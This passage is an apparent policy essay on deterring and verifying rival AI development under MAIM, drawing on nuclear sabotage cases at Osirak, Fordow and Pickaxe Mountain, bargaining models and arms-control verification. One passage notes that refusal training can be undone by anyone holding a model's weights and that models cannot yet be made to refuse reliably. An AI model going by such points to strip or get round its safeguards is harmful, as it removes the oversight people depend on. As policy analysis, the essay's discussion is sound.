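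Analysts who studied Iranian documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 gave another explanation for Fordow. They say it began in the early 2000s as part of a plan to make uranium for bombs. Both accounts may be true, since a state that wants a secret weapon has reason to bury its plant even if nobody threatens it. No foreign air force had bombed Iran's enrichment programme when the digging began, so if Iran was telling the truth about its motive, the threat of an attack was enough to make it harden the plant.

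Iran's next mountain site, known as Pickaxe Mountain, is easier to trace to an attack. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked an above-ground hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iran called it sabotage and announced that it would build the replacement inside a nearby mountain. The new hall was meant to do the same job as the old one, so sabotage is the most plausible reason for the move underground.

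### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and on 22 June American aircraft hit three of them, including Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but the Pentagon soon said the delay was up to two years. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials have said that enrichment has stopped as a result.

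Outsiders know much less about Iran's enriched uranium than they did before the US-Israeli bombing. When the bombing started, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) say this would be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had verified almost all of it before the war, but in June 2026 the IAEA wrote in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could say nothing about the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

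Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but an attack on Iran's nuclear programme began that day and prevented the inspection. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it worked or whether it contained uranium.

Some of Iran's secrecy began before the bombing. Iran stopped allowing the more intrusive kind of inspection in February 2021, under a law that its parliament had passed days after assassins killed the country's leading nuclear weapons scientist. The law was also a response to American sanctions. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failures going back to 2019, but inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants until the war. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) quotes letters in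 which Iran called normal inspections "untenable" while threats continued and said that ending the threats would make cooperation possible. A government that wanted to hide something would say the same, so the letters don't show whether the threats were Iran's real motive.

The loss of inspections soon mattered. In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, starting the war in which Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres. The war had several motives and should not be attributed to the traffic, but one of its declared aims was to destroy the nuclear programme, which the attackers could no longer observe from the ground.

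### Pickaxe Mountain

Work has continued at Pickaxe Mountain, which FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) describes as deeper than Fordow and possibly beyond the reach of air strikes. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, but others have seen the same activity. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, the imagery analyst Joseph Bermudez (2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. By contrast, Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported little movement at the Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow plants in July 2026.

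Nobody outside Iran knows what Pickaxe Mountain is for. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports that Israeli intelligence concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the 2025 war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* notes that Iran may only have wanted to protect its surviving centrifuges from bombing. Asked about the report, President Trump said that Iran may have moved them but "we don't have it on record", according to DW. Iran's president has said that satellite images cannot show what is happening at the site and that inspectors should come and look, but CSIS noted that his government was keeping them out.

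By September 2026 the United States had not struck Pickaxe Mountain, though Trump had threatened to. TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* called it Iran's hardest site to reach. According to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026), a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test munitions that might go deeper than the bombs the United States dropped in 2025. Hardening seems to have protected the site for a time, but also to have given the attacker a reason to develop more powerful weapons.

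Most credible estimates of how long attacks delayed the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes range from a few months to a few years. This weakens MAIM's threat of sabotage, because a lagging state has less reason to risk retaliation to delay a rival's project than to end it.

### Attacks that states considered and rejected

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare. Braut-Hegghammer counts only three up to 2011 that were aimed narrowly at nuclear facilities: those on Osirak, al-Kibar and a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* therefore also includes cases in which a government considered bombing a rival's facilities but did not. In an earlier statistical study, he and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, countries that they had already fought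 or that were highly autocratic.

That pattern makes the cases above misleading if taken alone. The targets were already bitter enemies of the attackers and might have pursued the bomb in secret anyway, which makes the attacks look more counterproductive than they were. On the other hand, attackers tend to choose targets they can hit easily, which makes attacks look more effective than they would be elsewhere. The greatest success of a policy of threats would be a government that never started a nuclear programme because it feared an attack, but such a case would leave hardly any evidence.

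In the early Cold War, the United States considered attacking the Soviet nuclear programme. HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak* quotes the military planner George Lincoln, who thought striking first might be desirable but was "not politically feasible under our system". The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

American leaders discussed attacking China's nuclear programme more seriously. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the drawbacks and risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one the following month.

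In the model's terms, Washington expected a small power shift D and a large cost K, so it accepted the shift. It also understood its target poorly. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but debris from the test showed that it used uranium. A campaign focused on plutonium production would have missed the uranium for that bomb.

China hardened its programme although nobody attacked it. Fearing both American and Soviet strikes, it moved much of its defence industry inland in the 1960s, and in 1967 it began building a plutonium complex inside a mountain near Fuling, in the south-west. It abandoned the site after 17 years of work, before the reactor ran. Like Fordow, the case suggests that a believable threat can produce secrecy and hardening without being carried out. This is awkward for MAIM, which depends on a permanent threat. The Fuling complex also shows that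 hardening can waste a great deal of money, which Hendrycks and Khoja would regard as part of the benefit.

### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Iraq, Syria and Iran were weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. Because they could not hit back hard, attacking them carried little risk, and the attackers could return if a first strike was not enough. The United States has been much more careful with North Korea. Reiter quotes the American general Gary Luck, who warned that if the United States struck the North's nuclear facilities as Israel had struck Osirak, "they will be coming south", meaning North Korea would invade South Korea. A Chinese strike on American data centres, or an American strike on Chinese ones, would be much closer to the North Korean case than to Osirak. The nuclear record therefore does not support the idea that great powers would routinely bomb each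 other's projects, and the decision not to attack China in 1964 is evidence against it.

Nuclear weapons also depend on a narrow and recognisable technology. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. Even so, they lost track of more than 400 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium once they could no longer visit the sites. An AI project is harder to recognise from outside, and would probably be harder to find again after an attack.

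In one respect, though, AI would be harder to drive underground. Iraq gave up little when it moved its nuclear scientists out of sight, because their programme earned no money. AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars from public products and employ researchers who can leave. A government that hid its whole AI industry would lose much of the wealth it hoped to gain. It would more likely keep the commercial business in the open and move the most sensitive research, which a rival would most want to watch, to protected sites.

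Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that an attack is most likely to end a programme that depends on foreign suppliers and has few experts, and most likely to speed up one that is already advanced. The leading state in AI has an advanced programme by definition, and it has many engineers who know how to build the next model. An American project that lost a data centre would therefore resemble Iran's nuclear programme much more than Syria's. China may be more exposed to a loss of foreign supplies, because it still has trouble making the best chips.

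Finally, the nuclear threats were one-sided. Iraq could not deter Israel in 1981 by threatening its reactor at Dimona, and Saddam responded to Israel's attack by secretly seeking a deterrent. Under MAIM each side could sabotage the other, so a victim could retaliate in kind instead of hiding. Mutual vulnerability might make both sides more cautious, but it also gives both a reason to hide and harden their projects. The nuclear cases cannot show which effect would be stronger, because none involved two rivals that could threaten each other's programmes on roughly equal terms.

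## Can inspections and agreed limits keep the balance stable?

The attacks on Iraq's and Iran's nuclear programmes deprived the attackers of much of the information that inspectors had been supplying. A threat of sabotage might work better as a way to enforce an agreement in which the leading state accepts limits and inspections and its rivals leave its permitted projects alone. The theoretical case for such a bargain predates the debate about AI.

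### Bargaining over power itself

In Fearon's and Powell's models, states bargain only over the pie. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why they don't also bargain over the power shift. If nobody believes a rising state's promise to be generous later, the state could instead give up some of the weapons, territory or resources that are about to make it strong. He added a stock of resources to the model, in which each state's share determines its odds of winning a war in the next period. An offer covers both the pie and the resources. He proved that war never breaks out in this version if both sides have full information, however large or sudden the shift would otherwise have been.

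The concession works because it takes effect before the next round of bargaining. The rising state will have less strength, so it doesn't have to promise to use that strength gently. Since the resources can be split in any proportion, some split always leaves both states better off than fighting would.

In the baseline example, a shift of 0.4 leads to war, which is worth 8 pies to each state. If the leading state gives up enough to hold the shift at 0.28, the lagging state can get 8.14 pies by waiting, and the leading state gets 11.86. Sabotage that works 30 per cent of the time produces the same expected shift, but unlike a limit that holds, it can fail, and a lagging state that sees its attempt fail has reason to fight.

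Chadefaux finds many such bargains in history. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose growing navy worried Britain, scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. He suspects that many more cases leave no trace, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may choose not to arm. For this reason, the eighteenth-century French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's.

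Scrapped battleships take years to replace, so scrapping them reassures a rival. A pause in AI development is a much weaker concession because the chips and researchers remain, and work could resume the next day. To offer as much reassurance as the naval treaty did, a leading state would have to give up something it could not quickly recover, such as its chips.

### Where the bargain breaks down

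Chadefaux identifies three obstacles, and all of them apply to AI. One is the presence of other rivals. If the United States limited its AI to reassure Russia, it would also weaken itself against China. Suppose the United States would win a war with Russia 80 per cent of the time, and that China's chance of then defeating it would be 0.4 after an American victory and 0.7 after a defeat, or 0.46 on average. If the concessions needed to satisfy Russia would raise China's chance to 0.6, then in his model the United States would fight Russia unless the war would cost the two of them more than about 0.13 of the value of what they are competing over. A war between nuclear powers would cost far more, so Washington is more likely to refuse the concession than to start a war. Refusing would leave Russia with its motive for sabotage. A limit that also bound China would remove most of the difficulty.

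Domestic politics can also undermine agreed limits. An assassin shot the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, in 1930, after he had signed a naval agreement that many on the right and in the army considered treason. A new government may abandon the last one's concessions. American AI belongs mainly to private companies, which would lose money under a strict limit and could lobby the next president to end it. But the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can make arms control possible, because states that used to expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

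The most important obstacle for AI is that states cannot easily trade some kinds of power. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or doesn't, so it may have to choose between conceding too much and too little. An intelligence recursion may be similar. A state also cannot hand back what its researchers know. Chadefaux thinks knowledge is a less serious problem than it seems, because it produces power only in combination with material resources, which a state can cut to compensate. If the two count equally in his formula, the permitted number of chips would have to halve every time algorithms became twice as efficient, so a fixed limit on computing power would not keep the balance of power stable.

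His proof also assumes that the sources of power produce no other benefits. AI does produce them, since a model that helps design weapons may also earn money from customers. Fearon found in 1996 that bargaining can still succeed in such cases, but Chadefaux showed that this depends on both states valuing the future equally. If the rising state values the future less than the declining state does, it will not make large sacrifices now, and the declining state will fight to avoid its expected losses. Chadefaux suggests that a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy would be the most dangerous pair, because democratic leaders may be less patient. The United States and China fit this description, though he warns that nobody can observe a government's patience directly.

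### What a threat of sabotage can buy

Chadefaux's result holds only if each state can see what the other has kept, and states rarely volunteer that information. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give rivals the leverage to demand it. They cite as a model the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI because they think states would cheat unless others could verify compliance or threaten force to uphold it.

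The detection example from the discussion of hidden projects shows how the threat of sabotage can make a leading state accept inspections. If the lagging state never strikes, a secret project is worth 38 units to the leading state (a gain of 40 minus the 2 spent on it), so the leading state has no reason to admit an inspector. If the lagging state is willing to strike and notices half of all projects, the leading state expects to lose 8.7 units, partly through strikes on sites where it is building nothing. It would then accept any inspection that reduced its payoff by less than 8.7 units and raised the probability of detection above the threshold of 76 per cent. If spies and satellites find half of all secret projects and inspectors find 60 per cent of the rest, the probability is 80 per cent, which is above the threshold.

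Some agreements might hold without the threat of sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both. Both pause if they fear the catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little. Between these cases is a region called Trust, where each would rather pause if the other does but will race if it expects the other to. Inspection alone might be enough there, because each state needs only to see that its rival has paused. The threat matters more if at least one state would race even while its rival paused. Roussel and colleagues think this can happen when a lagging state sees a chance to overtake a cautious leader, so the lagging state may need deterring too. They think the room for a moratorium is limited now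 but growing, as experts and the public become more worried about losing control of AI.

Inspection must also catch a forbidden project before it pays off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, calculated what it takes to stop a state from cheating. In their model, one state could secretly arm, and its rival rewards it for not doing so. The reward can be as large as S, the value that both save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the rival withdraws it on discovering that the state has cheated. In each period, secret work succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails the rival notices it with probability τ. The state keeps the agreement if

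δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where G is its gain from success and k is the cost of a period's work. The left side is the reward it would expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it would expect to gain.

In the baseline example, war destroys 4 of the 20 pies, so S is 4. G is 6.4, because the leading state can expect 14.4 pies from a war after the shift and only 8 before. If a period's work uses up one pie, the agreement needs the following detection rates.

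| Chance that one period's secret work succeeds (λ) | Detection rate needed in each period (τ) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.8 or more | No rate is high enough |

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can react quickly, so little arming happens in any one period. Agreements then need very little inspection. Abecassis fears that a recursion could finish within weeks. A project that fast would be at the bottom of the table, where the lagging state usually learns of the cheating only once it has succeeded. An agreement on AI would therefore have to forbid something that happens well before a recursion, while there is still time to respond.

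### The inspector as saboteur

Inspection is useful, yet arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman blame a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to prove that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its rival to attack it. Where no level of access can prove compliance and still keep the state secure, the two sides will not sign an agreement.

They find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had ended its banned programmes, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. Naval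 limits succeeded in this period because spies could count large warships without permission. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

Under MAIM the trade-off is unusually harsh, because the state that sends the inspectors is the one threatening sabotage. An inspector who learns which data centre matters most, how it gets its power and what software it runs also learns how to stop it. In the bargaining model, this calms the lagging state, because its sabotage becomes more effective, but alarms the leading state.

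Suppose an agreement permits a power shift of 0.2, and the lagging state expects to lose 1.5 pies if it attempts sabotage, mostly through retaliation. If sabotage works 30 per cent of the time, its expected gain is 0.9 pies, so the lagging state leaves the permitted project alone. If the inspectors' reports raise the success rate to 90 per cent, the expected gain rises to 2.7 pies, which exceeds the expected loss. The prospect of losing the agreement might still restrain the lagging state, but the leading state would have to consider the danger before admitting inspectors.

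Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call speculative. The systems would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying. This might protect trade secrets quite well, but it would do less to hide sabotage targets, because a report on a site confirms that the site matters. Both governments would also have to trust the inspecting system, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

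### Telling weapons from products

The trade-off is milder for some technologies than for others. An inspector in a nuclear power station, for example, learns little about the country's army. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared the major weapon technologies of the previous 150 years by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how far the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian forms look the same, so an inspector would have to examine algorithms and training data closely. Because AI is so widespread, this would expose economic and military secrets far beyond the matter under inspection. They therefore think an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would fail.

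Their alternative is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run such systems on special chips, or develop them on separate networks. Outsiders would have to follow the rules to get the technology. Government policy has made military technology easier to recognise before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles had the same launch arrangements, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos while the rockets still stood in the open.

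Companies might accept inspections and limits for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments also buy a lot of AI and can refuse to buy from companies that don't take part.

The cartel would help with AI-guided missiles and drones, but MAIM's proponents mainly fear an intelligence recursion, which might take place in an ordinary commercial data centre with no weapon to watermark. Vaynman and Volpe also say that members would not cheat if being first to AGI did not give a state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its rivals, and if no state could keep a secret lead for long. In the bargaining model, these conditions amount to a small power shift, which would give the lagging state little reason to start a war even without the cartel.

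### Methods of verification in 2026

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with an agreement on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposed international agreements, one of which contains up to a hundred measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other contributors from both countries, describes approaches based on oversight, proof and the computing infrastructure itself. It reports that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly judges controls built into the hardware to be feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one flexible kind of hardware control could need several more years of development.

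*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how two suspicious governments could trust the same evidence. It proposes a device that would record an AI cluster's network traffic so that inspectors could later check what the cluster had done. The design is schematic and does not address how to find clusters that a state has not declared. Whether the detection probability rises much depends on solving that problem. If every declared data centre were perfectly recorded, a determined cheater would work elsewhere, and the lagging state would again depend on satellites, sales records and spies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that research on inspection may also help cheaters by showing them what to avoid.

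No diplomatic agreement uses any of these methods yet. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Both were moving forward in November, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). An incident channel could help prevent a mistaken attack, for example by letting one side explain an accident before the other reads it as sabotage, but it does not limit either country's power.

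### Demonstrating restraint

Limits and inspections restrict what the leading state builds. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could build powerful AI and still convince its rivals that it would not use the AI to threaten their survival. They examine costly signals, which are actions that make a stated intention more believable because they are costly to take. An aggressive government would also accept any fixed cost to keep its rivals patient, so the cost has to depend on what the state does after it becomes powerful.

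In the model, an aggressive government keeps its pledge only if the harm it would suffer from breaking it is at least as large as the value of dominance. In the baseline example, using its new strength is worth about 6 pies to the leading state. If a pie is the value of everything the two powers dispute for one year, the damage to the state's reputation would have to be worth about six years of it. The power shift makes damage that large unlikely, because a dominant state would care less about its reputation than states do now.

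Patell and Guest pair the power shift problem with the type shift problem, in which a state's intentions change. New leaders may take over, and even the current ones may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach, so rivals cannot rely on a signal that shows only what the present government wants.

A deposit could address both problems better than a pledge. The United States might keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, with the agreement that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The deposit would become more valuable as AI did, and the host could destroy it no matter who was president. This also comes close to Chadefaux's concession, because the hardware leaves the leading state's territory at once. But a dominant state might recover its chips by force, and Patell and Guest think the United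 States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

They also consider removing the option of domination, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to help with an attack, and engineers might design weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Such guarantees are hard to provide. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who holds its weights can easily undo the training that made it refuse. A model with general scientific ability could help to invent weapons or build a successor without the same restrictions. Rivals would also have to verify that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere, which is the same problem that undeclared clusters pose.

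Patell and Guest add that restraint is easier to demonstrate to a rival that expects to catch up after a few years, because the commitment only has to last until the rival catches up.

### Combining promises and threats

A threat of sabotage works before the leading state gains its new power and is of little use afterwards, while a promise of restraint matters only afterwards, so each can make up for the other's failures. In the baseline example, sabotage that works 20 per cent of the time leaves an expected shift of 0.32, which is above the war threshold of 0.29. A 20 per cent chance that the leading state would restrain itself has the same effect alone. Together they reduce the expected shift to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.26, so the lagging state waits even though neither is very reliable.

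A promise of restraint does not reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, so a rival that fears an accident will still want to be able to stop the project. An agreed limit low enough to prevent the dangerous system from being built would also satisfy that rival, if the rival could verify that the limit was being followed.

An agreement also makes the threat of sabotage more effective. When rivals sabotage on suspicion, the leading state gains little by behaving well. In the detection example, if its rival would notice only half of all secret projects, a state with no such project still suffers a strike about 87 per cent of the time. With adequate inspection, the leading state can avoid attack by complying.

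The threat of sabotage can also undermine the agreement, because deterrence requires the lagging state to credibly promise that it will leave permitted projects alone, although it would often gain by wrecking them. Every new hacking tool it prepares makes this promise less believable and gives the leading state another reason to harden its sites and turn inspectors away. Carrying out the threat harms inspections even more, as the IAEA's loss of access in Iran showed.

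A joint off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, might reduce this conflict by letting states disable destabilising projects together. Much would depend on who could use it. If both governments had to agree, the leading state could break the limit and then refuse to use the switch. If either could act alone, the lagging state would have a form of sabotage that always worked, and could use it against a permitted project or to extract concessions. The switch could instead unlock only when inspectors reported a violation, but then the leading state would have to trust the inspectors with its whole AI industry, and the lagging state would have to trust them to find any project the switch did not reach.
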